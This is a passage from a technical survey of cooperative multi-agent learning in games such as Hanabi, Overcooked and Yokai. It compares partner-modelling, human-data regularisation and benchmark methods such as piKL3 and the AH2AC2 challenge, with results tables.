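Ben chooses his hints by looking at Ana's cards, which she can't see, so she can't check directly whether a hint fits a convention. Zand, Parker-Holder and Roberts (2022), in *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination*, had an agent guess its hand and its partner's type together. On each turn, the agent does the following:

1. It assumes a type for its partner and draws a hand that would explain the partner's last move.
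2. It assumes that hand and draws a type that would explain the same move.
3. It plays as a copy of the type it has drawn most often so far.

The agent also discards any type that would almost never have made the move it saw, which is the strictness that PLASTIC avoids.

The library contained seven policies: two self-play agents trained separately with a method called MAPPO, a Rainbow agent and four rule-based programs. Zand and colleagues used each as the partner, first with its policy in the library and then without it.

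| Partner | In the library | Missing, first game | Missing, after four earlier games | Best fixed choice when missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, first run | 22.96 | 10.44 | 14.52 | 16.41 |
| MAPPO, second run | 21.74 | 11.90 | 14.86 | 15.66 |
| Rainbow | 19.98 | 11.36 | 14.21 | 16.30 |
| Holmesbot | 13.79 | 13.31 | 17.33 | 17.49 |
| Valuebot | 16.10 | 14.28 | 17.24 | 17.44 |
| Iggi | 16.09 | 10.03 | 11.05 | 13.24 |
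| Piers | 16.35 | 9.92 | 11.43 | 12.75 |

When the partner's policy was missing from the agent's library, the average score fell from 18.1 to 11.6. This was twice the 5.8 the agent would average by picking one of the other policies at random and keeping it. In the repeated games, the agent kept its final choice from the first game that scored any points, which raised the average to 14.4, close to the 15.6 possible with the best fixed choice. The library therefore limits the agent's score, since the agent can only find the nearest match in it.

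In many of the games that scored zero, the agent ended up with the most compatible policy available. It may have found that policy too late to keep the team from running out of lives, or the policy may not have been compatible enough.

### When the agent changes what it is measuring

A designer can also describe partners by a few general habits. Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi*, used two measures, each running from 0 to 1:

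- **Information per play** is how much a player knows about the cards it plays. A player who scores 1 knows both the colour and the rank of every card it plays, and one who scores 0 knows neither.
- **Communicativeness** is how often a player gives a hint when a token is available.

The researchers divided each measure into 20 intervals, which gave 400 combinations. An evolutionary search then tried a million agents, each with an ordered list of 15 rules such as "discard your oldest card", and kept the best agent for each combination. Each of three runs filled about 310 of the combinations. The kept agents averaged about 10 points when playing with copies of themselves, and the best scored 20.43.

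The researchers then compared three ways of playing with these agents. They counted the points from lost games, so their scores aren't comparable with those of Zand and colleagues.

| Strategy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always use the policy that does best across the whole pool | 12.04 |
| Learn the partner's true habits from outside the game and use the policy that suits them | 12.72 |
| Estimate the partner's habits during play and use the policy that seems to suit them | 10.35 |

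Knowing the partner's habits raised the score by 0.7 points, but trying to estimate them lowered it by 1.7. The estimates were off by an average of 0.11 for communicativeness and 0.27 for information per play, both more than twice the interval width of 0.05.

The agent kept its records of a partner from one game to the next, so a lack of evidence can't explain these errors. Canaan and colleagues think the partners behaved differently with the adaptive agent than with copies of themselves, the setting in which the researchers had measured their habits. If a partner plays any card that is likely enough to fit, what it knows about that card depends on the hints it receives. The adaptive agent gave different hints, so it changed the habit it was trying to measure. Complete policies, like those in Zand and colleagues' library, avoid this problem because they predict a partner's moves in any situation,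 including those the agent's own hints create.

Canaan and colleagues suggest that an agent might get better estimates by trying several strategies and recording how its partner responds to each. The ten sample games in the Hanabi Challenge would also help, since they show how the partner plays without the newcomer, and studying them risks no life tokens. In 2020, Canaan and colleagues knew of no published agent that used these games.

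Adapting can still help a little. The winner of a 2018 Hanabi competition searched ahead during play and used Bayes' rule to track which of several model agents its partner most resembled. It scored 13.28 with unfamiliar partners. Canaan and colleagues' entry, which followed a fixed list of rules, came second with 12.85.

### Few-shot coordination

If no known policy fits the new partner, the agent can go on training with it. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, tested how quickly Hanabi agents improve this way. They measured adaptation regret, the total number of points an agent falls short while it adapts:

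$$R_T = T C^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t\right].$$

Here $C_t$ is the score at step $t$ and $C^*$ is the highest possible score, which they set at 25. An agent that scores 5, 10 and 15 has a regret of 75 − 30 = 45. To keep its regret low, an agent must start well and improve quickly.

Nekoei and colleagues took agents trained by ordinary self-play, Other-Play or off-belief learning and trained each one further with five fixed partners, using the same simple learning algorithm for every agent. Adapting to a partner trained by a different method generally took millions of games, and at least thousands even with carefully tuned settings. At ten games a day, a person would need more than 270 years to play a million.

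Agents designed for zero-shot coordination didn't adapt faster. With the most varied set of partners, the off-belief agent and a simple self-play agent started at about the same score. The self-play agent was ahead after 20,000 games, and the off-belief agent overtook it only after about 200,000. Agents trained with Other-Play did worse than the same kinds of agents trained without it. The researchers note that nothing in these agents' original training taught them to adapt quickly.

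The test measures how fast an agent can adapt by changing its network, which is the slowest method. Zand and colleagues' agent improved after a single game because it only had to choose among policies it already had.

### Partners who are out of sight

Every Hanabi player sees every move, but a cook or a robot may lose sight of its partner. PLASTIC needs a full view of the scene to identify a team. *RecBayes* (2025) replaces PLASTIC's hand-built calculation with a neural network that has a memory. The network trains on limited-view records of earlier games and learns to estimate the probability of each known team and task.

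The agent that Yang and colleagues introduced in October 2026 doesn't match its partner to a known type. Instead, a separate part of its network keeps track of three things:

- where the partner is now and where it will be at several later moments,
- what the partner will do in the next few moves,
- what the partner tends to do over a longer period.

During training, the correct answers come from recorded games. For the partner's location, the training target also gives some probability to every place the partner could have reached since the agent last saw it. This discourages the agent from being too sure about a partner it can't see. During play, the agent relies on its own view, which in the main test was a seven-by-seven grid of squares.

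In the open kitchen, better practice partners accounted for 18 points of the agent's lead over GAMMA. Adding location predictions alone gained another 32 points, behaviour predictions alone 29, and both together 67. When the researchers blocked the predictions during play, the score fell most with the partners who spent the most time out of sight. In a trial, 66 people scored higher with this agent than with two rival agents, and ranked it first most often.

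These predictions help two cooks share a kitchen. They would help a Hanabi player less, because the player can see what a partner did but may not know what the action meant.

### When both players adapt

PLASTIC and the Hanabi methods were all tested with partners that followed fixed policies. Barrett and colleagues note that the problem can become recursive if each player models the other, because what Ana should expect from Ben then depends on what Ben expects from Ana.

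In the button game, this can go wrong when both players adapt at once. Suppose two players press different buttons, and each then switches to the button the other just pressed. They fail to match again, and will keep failing as long as they both follow this rule. If each switches with probability 1/2 instead, exactly one switches half the time, so they match after two more rounds on average.

Old evidence can also mislead an agent. Suppose Ana is 95 per cent sure that Ben reads her hints as "play it", but he has just switched to "keep it" because he thinks she prefers that. When he keeps the next card she hints at, her estimate falls only to 72 per cent. A second kept card lowers it to 24 per cent. If she has meanwhile played two cards that he wanted her to keep, the team may have only one life left.

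A partner's play can change during a game even if its network doesn't. Dizdarević and colleagues built imitations of human players that stay fixed after training but respond to everything that has happened in the game, so an unexpected move can change how they play from then on. ConventionPlay and NestRL prepare agents for such partners.

### The cost of ignoring conventions

An agent can avoid all these mistakes by inferring nothing from its partner's moves beyond what the rules reveal. This is safe in a single game with a stranger, but it gives up a lot if the two keep playing together. Hayler and colleagues treat forming a convention during play as a separate challenge from finding a safe option when no convention exists.

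In the Cat and Dog game, the safe option of removing the wall earns 5 points every time. Suppose Alice and Bob play $N$ games, and Bob always follows one of the two light codes, each equally likely. If Alice uses the light in the first game, the team scores 0 on average, but Bob's guess reveals his code. They score 10 in every later game, for an average total of $10(N-1)$, compared with $5N$ for always removing the wall. The two plans earn the same average total over two games, and using the light earns more over three or more. Over 20 games, it earns 190 points on average instead of 100.

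This works only if Bob is willing to guess. If he is as cautious as Alice and declines, the team earns 0.5 and she learns nothing about how he would read the light. If both keep avoiding risk, they can play indefinitely without forming a code.

In Hanabi, off-belief agents that infer nothing from each other's choices score about 3 points less than those at level 4. Partners who play only once may reasonably accept that loss for safety, but over a hundred games it adds up to more than 300 points.

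## How much does data from human players help?

An agent that learns its partner's conventions during a game can lose points while it learns. If the designer has recordings of people playing, the agent can learn some of those conventions before it plays with anyone.

### Why copying people isn't enough

The simplest way to use recordings is behavioural cloning. A network sees everything a player had observed up to some point in a game and learns to predict the player's next move. Training minimises

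$$-\sum_{(\tau, a)} \log \pi(a \mid \tau),$$

which is low when the network gives high probability to the moves people really made. During play, the clone usually makes the move it considers most likely.

A clone learns only from positions that people reached. Suppose a clone makes a move no person would have made once in every 100 turns. In a typical 65-turn game of Hanabi, two clones have only a 52 per cent chance of avoiding such a move ($0.99^{65} \approx 0.52$). The move may lead to a position unlike any in the recordings, so the next move is more likely to be wrong too.

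More data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Dizdarević and colleagues trained two-player clones on 101,096 games from hanab.live, but these still scored zero in 11 and 18 per cent of games with copies of themselves. Their three-player clones learned from 46,525 games and scored zero in 66 and 76 per cent.

Clones also tend to play like middling players. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a clone on about 235,000 games from Board Game Arena, in which people averaged 15.88 points. It predicted 64 per cent of the moves in new games and scored 19.72 with a copy of itself. It probably beat the human average partly because choosing the most likely move filters out many slips. But it was much weaker than a good player, and an agent that practises only with this clone may not learn to work with stronger partners.

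### Training a partner for the clone

A designer can use the clone as a practice partner instead of as the finished agent. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, did this in Overcooked, which they simplified from the video game for the purpose. They recorded pairs of people in five kitchens and kept between 12 and 17 games for each, dropping those that scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone. For each kitchen, they then took these steps:

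1. They split the games into two halves and trained a clone on each. One clone served as the practice partner and the other, the human proxy, was kept for testing.
2. They added a rule that made a clone move at random after three steps in the same place, because clones sometimes got stuck walking into each other.
3. They trained a new agent to score as well as possible with the first clone. In most kitchens the agent began with self-play and gradually switched to the clone. Without this start, it tended to let the clone do all the work.

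Self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves, but with the human proxy they struggled to match even a plain clone. The agent trained with the first clone did much better, but still fell short of an agent trained with the proxy itself, so errors in the human model lowered its score.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each person played in all five kitchens with one of three agents: one trained by self-play, one trained in a small population of agents, and one trained with the clone. The clone-trained agent scored significantly higher than the self-play agent ($p = 0.01$) and the population agent ($p < 0.01$). It scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of the other agents in the remaining two.

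| Kitchen | What makes it hard | How the clone-trained agent did with people |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily collide | Better than both rivals and than two people together |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks have to pass each other on a loop | Better than both rivals and than two people together |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs | As good as that from one side, but from the other it left most of the hard work to its partner |
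| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make soup alone | Less well, because the clone was a poor model of people |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across the counter beats carrying them | Less well, for the same reason |

The agents' behavior explains some of the difference. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited there for soup while its human partner filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents played as if everyone would circle in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The clone-trained agent used both pots and often let the person choose the route.

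The advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy, probably because people learned to work around an inflexible agent. The advantage also depended partly on which games were counted. The researchers excluded 41 games that were incomplete or in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. When they added the uncooperative games back, the lead over self-play was not quite statistically significant ($p = 0.06$).

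It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from learning human habits. A clone plays more erratically than a self-play agent, so its partner practises in more kinds of situations, which could also explain the benefit. Carroll and colleagues thought this was unlikely, partly because training in a population, which should also make an agent robust, hadn't helped. But their population had only three agents. In later experiments, extra starting states and larger populations improved cooperation in Overcooked without any human data.

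People playing Overcooked may often not follow clear conventions. Sarkar and colleagues looked at 5,000 situations from their agent's games with people in Coordination Ring. In 2,349 of them, the person's play matched one of the researchers' eight conventions with a probability above 50 per cent.

Since Fictitious Co-Play, Overcooked researchers have mostly trained agents with varied sets of partners. Some of these partners are still based on knowledge of people, such as the generated partners in GAMMA or the partners with human-like preferences in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*. Training a best response to a single clone of human players is now used mainly as a baseline for newer methods.

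### Staying close to human play

A best response can exploit the mistakes of the clone it trains with. In Hanabi, an agent trained with the Board Game Arena clone scored 23.19 with it, far above the 19.72 that the clone scored with itself. Hu and colleagues suspect that the agent had overfitted to the clone, perhaps by finding odd moves that make the clone respond well but would confuse a person.

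A designer can discourage this by charging the agent for departing from human play. If $\pi_h$ is the clone and $Q(a)$ is the estimated score after move $a$, the agent maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a) \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_h(a)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the agent plays exactly like the clone and grows as they differ. The best policy under this objective is

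$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_h(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

If the clone made every move equally often, the penalty would reduce to the bonus for varied moves that Forkel and colleagues used.

Suppose an agent can give one of two hints. People give the first 90 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent of the time. The first leads to an expected score of 20.0, and the agent calculates that the second leads to 20.5 with the clone.

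| $\lambda$ | Probability of the human hint |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% |
| 0.23 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 77% |
| 2 | 88% |

When $\lambda$ is small, a gain of half a point is enough to make the agent prefer the alien hint, but when $\lambda$ is large, the agent plays almost like the clone. An agent that always picks its top choice switches only if the gain exceeds $\lambda \ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2\lambda$ points, which is 0.22 points when $\lambda$ is 0.1 and 4.4 points when $\lambda$ is 2.

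The extra half point is only an estimate based on the clone. If a real partner misreads the unusual hint and the team loses a life, the agent would have done better to give the ordinary one. The penalty makes such errors less likely while still letting the agent avoid a human habit that loses many points.

### Human-regularised agents in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues used this penalty three times in a method called piKL3:

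1. **A better model of people.** Starting from the clone, a search program looked ahead for stronger moves, with penalties of several sizes. A new clone then learned from 250,000 of these games. It can imitate players of different strengths, and it scored between 21.81 and 22.66 with copies of itself. Generating the games took 500 graphics processors 42 hours.
2. **A best response.** A second agent learned to play with this improved model. A small penalty, with $\lambda = 0.1$, kept it close to the original clone when two moves were almost equally good.
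3. **Search during play.** Before each move, the finished agent simulates what might follow. Here $\lambda$ is 2, so the search overrules the agent's usual choice only to avoid a serious mistake. This is meant for unfamiliar positions, where a network can make very bad moves.

The researchers recruited 56 testers from board-game forums, social media and Hanabi chat groups. Each played one game with a human expert, one with a plain best response to the original clone and one with piKL3, in random order. The experts had all played for more than 500 hours. Nobody could chat, and the agents paused before moving so that testers couldn't easily tell who was human. A team that lost all its lives scored zero.

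| Testers | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| 2 newcomers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that both agents outperformed the experts as partners for a mixed group of strangers, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. If the two averages are independent, piKL3's 2.6-point lead over the experts is about 1.4 times its standard error. The difference between the two agents could easily be due to chance.

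Human experts did very well with each other and badly with beginners, probably because they relied on conventions that beginners didn't know. The agents had learned from players of all levels and did better than the experts when paired with beginners, but they scored several points lower than the experts when paired with an expert.

In a second trial, experts played up to 20 games each, alternating between the two agents and earning 60 cents a point. With piKL3 they averaged 22.23 points and reached a perfect score in 32 per cent of games, compared with 21.21 points and 23 per cent with the plain best response. Neither difference is conclusive ($p = 0.097$ for the averages and $p = 0.058$ for perfect scores). The researchers couldn't afford to test each part of piKL3 with people, so the trials don't show which of the three steps helped.

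### A few observations can be enough

Learning a whole policy by imitation takes many games because the agent must learn both how to play and which conventions people use. Self-play can teach it how to play. The agent then needs human data only to learn the conventions, and it may need very little.

In the button game, one recording of a person pressing A is enough data. If the designer starts one player on A and lets the other learn a best response, the pair will always end up pressing A.

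Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, turned this idea into a general method. Each agent learns by self-play and earns an additional reward for giving high probability to the recorded moves $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) + \lambda \sum_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}} \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

They tested it in three games, using other trained agents as the established group.

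In a traffic game, ten cars on a grid each earn a point for every goal they reach and lose five for hitting another car. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Twenty observations of a group, two for each car, were enough for a newcomer to drive on that group's side. An agent trained only to imitate the same 20 observations couldn't drive.

**Language.** A speaker sees which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to go to that landmark. There are $20 \times 19 \times 18 = 6{,}840$ ways to give each landmark its own symbol, so agents from separately trained pairs rarely understand each other. Cloning was enough to learn the speaker's part, which is only a list of three symbols. It failed badly for the listener, who also has to move around, but self-play with a fairly small number of observations worked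 for that part.

In Stag Hunt, two players can each collect plants worth 1 point or catch a stag together for 5 points each. Going after the stag alone earns nothing, so ordinary self-play settled on plants in every run. When given a moderate number of observations of players who hunted, the new agents often learned to hunt too, a better convention that self-play had missed.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also proved a result about a simplified version, in which players take turns learning best responses and the observations only set their starting policies. The result applies to games where each step one player takes towards a convention gives the other more reason to follow it. In these games, observations never reduce the number of starting points that lead to the group's convention, and a suitable observation increases it.

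The method assumes that the group has already settled on a stable convention and plays it well. Carroll and colleagues point out that people often don't, so they used imitation only to model the human player and trained the agent itself by reinforcement learning.

### Choosing a convention in words

A designer can also describe the convention in writing instead of recording human play. In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, Hu and Sadigh (2023) used a language model to turn a written instruction into the policy that the agent should stay close to.

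They first tried this in a game with five balls, some worth 1 point and the others −1. Alice can see the values and says a number. Bob can't see them, and he either takes a ball or ends the game. Once he takes a ball, its value becomes −1. Many codes are equally good. When Bob's instruction was to select the same number as his partner, all ten runs learned the natural code, in which he takes the ball Alice names and stops when she repeats a number. The language model couldn't determine when Bob should stop, so he learned that from the rewards.

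For Hanabi, the researchers wrote one instruction to play cards whose colour the partner names and another to play cards whose rank the partner names. A language model then answered yes or no to questions such as whether to play the card in position A after a particular hint. These answers formed the reference policy, and the agent learned the rest of the game by reinforcement learning, starting from a level-1 off-belief agent. In self-play, both versions scored about as well as an agent without instructions, and both followed the requested style.

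Ten people then played three games each:

| Partner | Average score | Games lost by running out of lives |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without instructions | 9.80 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction hidden from the person | 7.80 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction shown to the person | 18.70 | 1 of 10 |

The instruction helped only when people could read it, because without it a stranger can't tell whether the agent marks playable cards by colour or by rank. Zero-shot coordination rules out telling people the rule, since that is a form of agreement before the game. Where people can be told, though, a one-sentence explanation may help more than a lot of training.

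The researchers also applied an instruction to an agent that had finished training. This weakened its play with copies of itself and barely improved its cooperation with agents trained on that instruction.

### Whose conventions does the data contain?

The best argument for human data is that it shows which conventions people use, and these can't always be worked out from the rules. For example, no level of off-belief learning discovered the finesse in Hanabi.

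Fukushima and Puphal found that clones of human players kept the conventions people share with off-belief agents but lost those specific to people. One reason may be that some of these conventions are rarely used. Only about 2 per cent of the plays in their human games had the form of a finesse after a colour hint, so a clone can predict most moves correctly without learning to make one.

Small datasets have so far helped less in Hanabi than in Lerer and Peysakhovich's simpler games. Dizdarević and colleagues gave designers 1,858 two-player games to learn from and tested the resulting agents with imitations of human players. Off-belief learning, which used none of the games, did better than every method that used them. A best response to a clone trained on the full collection of games did better still, but it had an advantage because the imitations had learned from the same collection.

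Each of the two large Hanabi collections also reflects the people who use a single website. Hu and colleagues think their agents did worse with experts partly because experts tend to play on sites other than Board Game Arena. Fukushima and colleagues warn that games from hanab.live don't represent casual play, because the site has its own system of conventions that players are taught. Even players who had hardly met before seemed to share this system. Their plays failed 22 percentage points less often than expected from the literal content of the hints, compared with 26 points for all pairs on the site.

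Dizdarević and colleagues describe this system as a collection of techniques that players combine in different ways, so the games still contain varied styles. But an agent trained on these games may expect a finesse from a beginner who doesn't know the technique.

Collecting new data is easiest for popular games that people already play online. Hu and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it needs a lot of this data. Carroll and colleagues needed far fewer games, but they had to record people and train a new clone for every kitchen.

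## How are the methods compared, and which does best?

No method does best in every test, and the ranking depends on the game, the number of players and, above all, who the partners are. In two-player Hanabi, self-play with a large bonus for varied moves scores highest with partners from other runs of the same program. Other-Play leads in Yokai, a newer card game. When the partners are programs that imitate expert human players, off-belief learning does best among methods that use little or no human data.

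### Different seeds and different programs

Rerunning one program with different seeds tests whether chance alone can give its agents incompatible habits, but not whether agents would work well together if two teams wrote their own programs from the same description.

Wolski and colleagues imitated separate teams by varying details that such a description may leave open. They trained Other-Play agents in Yokai with three kinds of neural network and two sizes of bonus for varied moves. They then changed other settings, such as the number of layers, the starting weights and whether the learning rate fell during training. This gave 22 versions, which they ran with eight seeds each to produce 176 policies. They discarded the 11 versions that scored below 5 points in self-play.

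Agents from the remaining 11 versions scored almost the same with partners from their own version (4.89, 95 per cent confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) as with partners from other versions (4.85, interval 4.75 to 4.94). Pairing different versions could therefore still lower the score by a few tenths of a point, but a collapse like the one from 24 to 2.5 in Hanabi is very unlikely. Discarding weak versions seems fair, because a designer can check an agent's self-play score before releasing it.

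The experiment covers one game, one method and one underlying learning algorithm, and results from Hanabi are less reassuring. Hu and colleagues' Other-Play agents with larger networks developed different strategies and scored lower when paired with each other. Forkel and colleagues' agents trained with different bonuses cooperated well only when both bonuses were high and similar. Two teams that agreed to use a large bonus might therefore still need to agree on its approximate size.

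### A game where the order changes

With the best methods, agents from different training runs now score almost as well together in two-player Hanabi as with their own partners, so this test can no longer distinguish between those methods. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) proposes the game Yōkai as a harder test.

The players have to sort face-down cards into connected groups by colour. The full game has 16 cards in four colours, but most of the experiments used nine cards in three colours. On each turn, a player does the following:

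1. Look at two cards without showing them to anyone else.
2. Move one card.
3. Turn over a hint card, or place one that is already face up on top of a card.

A hint card shows one or more colours. Players use it to indicate the colour of the card underneath, but the rules don't require the hint to be true. Nobody can look at or move a card once it has a hint on it.

Instead of taking a turn, a player can end the game. If the cards are sorted, the team wins 5 points for every hint card still face down, 2 for every one turned over but not placed, and 1 for every correct hint, and loses 1 for every wrong hint. If the cards aren't sorted, the team scores zero or less. In the nine-card game, two players have four hint cards. If the cards are sorted, they score 4 for placing all four correctly, but 12 if they stop after placing two correctly, with the other two still face down.

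Good players therefore stop before they have seen every card, so they have to work out some colours from what their partner does. For example, if you know that a card is blue, and your partner looks at it and a second card, then moves the blue card next to the second, the second card is probably blue too.

The table shows results for two players and nine cards. The agents, but not the people, had a memory aid that kept showing them the colour of every card they had looked at.

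| Players | Own partner | Strangers | Games with strangers that ended early in a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 | 18% |
| Self-play with a large bonus for varied moves | 7.5 | 4.1 | 50% |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 63% |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 53% |
| People | – | 5.7 | 65% |

In two-player Hanabi, the large bonus did best with unfamiliar partners, followed by off-belief learning and then Other-Play. In Yokai, Other-Play did best of the three, followed by the large bonus and then off-belief learning. Other-Play's lead over the large bonus is uncertain, because the bonus agents' score of 4.1 has a standard error of 0.8. With three players, the large bonus failed because agents learned to end the game on their first move. They won only when the cards happened to be sorted already, about 4 per cent of the time.

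Off-belief learning is harder to apply in Yokai than in Hanabi. In Hanabi, a hint is true even when a player chooses it at random, so a level-1 agent can learn from it. In Yokai, a randomly placed hint gives no information about the card underneath, so an agent that assumes its partner's past moves were random has no reason to believe it. Training is also harder because the belief network has to treat hints as unreliable and the imagined games have to run for longer.

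Other-Play needs the right list of symmetries. Ruhdorfer and colleagues shuffled the colours and also rotated the board, because agents can learn habits such as always gathering one colour in the same place. When they only shuffled the colours, as one would in Hanabi, the score with unseen partners fell from 4.8 to 2.1. When they only rotated the board, it stayed at 4.8.

The human score is only a rough guide because it comes from 25 games among five people. But people played a harder version of the game, without the memory aid the agents had. Without that aid, the Other-Play agents scored 0, or 0.3 with a network designed to remember more.

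### Partners trained by other methods

Cross-play between different algorithms is a separate test. Wolski and colleagues point out that it falls outside zero-shot coordination as Treutlein and colleagues defined it, because under that definition the designers agree on a method first. This kind of cross-play is closer to ad hoc teamwork, and its results depend heavily on which agents the examiner chooses.

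The choice of test partner greatly affected the results for off-belief learning. Hu and colleagues' agents scored almost as well with agents from other training runs as with copies of themselves, but much worse with Rank Bot, which prefers rank hints, and with a model trained to imitate human players.

An agent can also do well with some sets of partners without understanding conventions. Fukushima and colleagues simulated 100 games for each of 49 pairings of hand-written Hanabi programs, and most of the cards the programs played were already certain to be safe. In human pairs, plays failed 26 percentage points less often than the literal content of the hints predicted. An agent could therefore cooperate well with the programs and still misunderstand people.

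### Building imitations of human players

Dizdarević and colleagues designed the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge to give everyone the same human-like partners. They collected 147,621 two- and three-player Hanabi games from hanab.live and released 3,079 of them for designers to use. They used the full collection to build the four partners, called human proxies, two for two-player games and two for three-player games.

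They began by training clones to predict people's moves. The clones lost all their lives too often to be useful partners, so the researchers trained them further by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from human play. If $\pi_{BC}$ is the original clone and $\pi$ is the proxy, training minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{self-play}} + \lambda \sum_a \pi_{BC}(a)\log\frac{\pi_{BC}(a)}{\pi(a)}.$$

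The first term is the usual self-play loss, which training lowers by finding moves that score better. The second is a Kullback-Leibler divergence like the one in piKL3, but with the two policies swapped. It becomes large when the proxy almost never makes a move that people often make. The weight $\lambda$ was between 0.1 and 0.3.

When playing with copies of themselves, the two-player proxies lost all their lives in at most 0.1 per cent of games and the three-player proxies in less than 0.4 per cent. Both rates were far lower than those of the clones.

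### Do the proxies play like people?

In two-player games kept out of training, the proxies' first choice matched the human player's move 63 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the clones. The human's move was among the proxies' top four choices 95 per cent of the time. In three-player games, the proxies matched 44 per cent of moves and the clones 51 per cent.

The proxies also cooperated well with the clones. In one three-player test, a clone scored 7.19 with copies of itself but 18.92 with two proxies. This suggests the proxies kept the conventions the clone had learned and were better at avoiding disasters.

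Another experiment showed that the penalty was necessary. The researchers took a two-player clone that matched 67 per cent of human moves and trained it further by self-play without the penalty. The resulting agent stopped losing all its lives, but it matched only 33 per cent of human moves and cooperated poorly with the original clone. With the penalty ($\lambda = 0.13$), the agent still matched 61 per cent, and its score with a copy of itself rose from 19.53 to 23.42.

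Canaan and colleagues' two measures also gave similar results for people and proxies. In the two-player games, people averaged 0.44 for information per play, and the proxies scored 0.43 and 0.44. For communicativeness, people averaged 0.47, and the proxies scored 0.45 and 0.48. These are broad averages, so players with different conventions could get the same scores.

Finally, the researchers went through one game move by move and judged that the proxies had followed the players' conventions on 88 per cent of turns. In one lapse, a player failed to play a blue 3 on three consecutive turns after its partner had marked the card as playable.

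These checks are good evidence that the proxies play like these people when their partners also play that way. In the challenge, however, the proxies often play with agents that don't follow the conventions. The checks don't show whether a person would respond to a strange hint as the proxies do.

### The scores

The proxies stay on the organisers' server, so designers can't train with them. A designer registers an experiment in advance and receives a key for a single test of 1,000 games for each number of players. The agent sees only what a player in its seat would see. A team that loses all its lives scores zero. In the three-player test, the agent sometimes fills two seats, so it also has to cooperate with a copy of itself.

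Dizdarević and colleagues reported these scores in 2025:

| Agent | Two players: mean | Two players: median | Three players: mean | Three players: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | – | – |
| Best response to a clone, small dataset | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 | 12 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 | 6 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 18 |
| Proxy recipe, small dataset | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 | 16 |
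| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 | 18 |
| Clone, small dataset | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 | 0 |
| *Best response to a clone, full dataset* | 22.59 | 23 | 18.80 | 19 |
| *Human proxies* | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 | 21 |

The last two rows are reference points, because designers don't have the full dataset. The announcement of the challenge (AH2AC2) lists these scores as an initial leaderboard and directs readers to the challenge's website for newer ones.

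Means and medians differ because lost games count as zero. If an agent loses all its lives in 30 per cent of games and scores 20 in the rest, its mean is 14 and its median is 20. Other-Play's two-player results resemble this example. Fictitious Co-Play had almost the same mean but a lower median, so it probably lost all its lives less often and scored less when it survived. A designer who cares most about avoiding lost games might prefer Fictitious Co-Play, even though Other-Play did better in a typical game.

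DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, shows the same effect more strongly. When given a description of the conventions, it had a median score of 0 in two-player games, so it lost all its lives in about half of them or more. Its mean score was 9.91, so it must have averaged nearly 20 in the others.

Its first place with three players is much less certain. It led the next agent by only 0.6 points, and because it played only 100 games, the margin of error is roughly 1.5 points either way. The published three-player prompt also swaps the numbers of hint tokens and lives, giving three hint tokens and eight lives, although it later gives the correct rule that the game ends when three lives are lost.

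The researchers could not test off-belief learning with three players because they had no three-player agent trained with that method. The ranking of the other methods changed with three players. The best response to a clone fell from 19.41 to 11.89, while the proxy recipe rose from 12.76 to 14.03, the highest score among the trained agents.

### What decides the order?

The small-dataset clones learned from only 1,000 games for each number of players. The two-player clone matched 46 per cent of human moves but was a terrible partner, scoring 2.12. An agent trained to cooperate with this clone scored 19.41. It began training with self-play, from which it could learn to play well, and could then pick up some human conventions from the clone.

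The challenge also has an optional test of how well agents predict human moves. The two-player clone did best of the candidates on this test but worst at cooperating. The best response to that clone matched only 25 per cent of human moves but came second at cooperating. An agent can cooperate well with imitations of people without moving as people do, but it must understand their hints and give hints they understand.

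Each row in the table comes from a single trained agent, so the 1,000 games don't show how much another run of the same method would differ. For the methods that used the small dataset, the researchers trained three agents and entered the one that best predicted human moves. They trained the Fictitious Co-Play and self-play agents only once.

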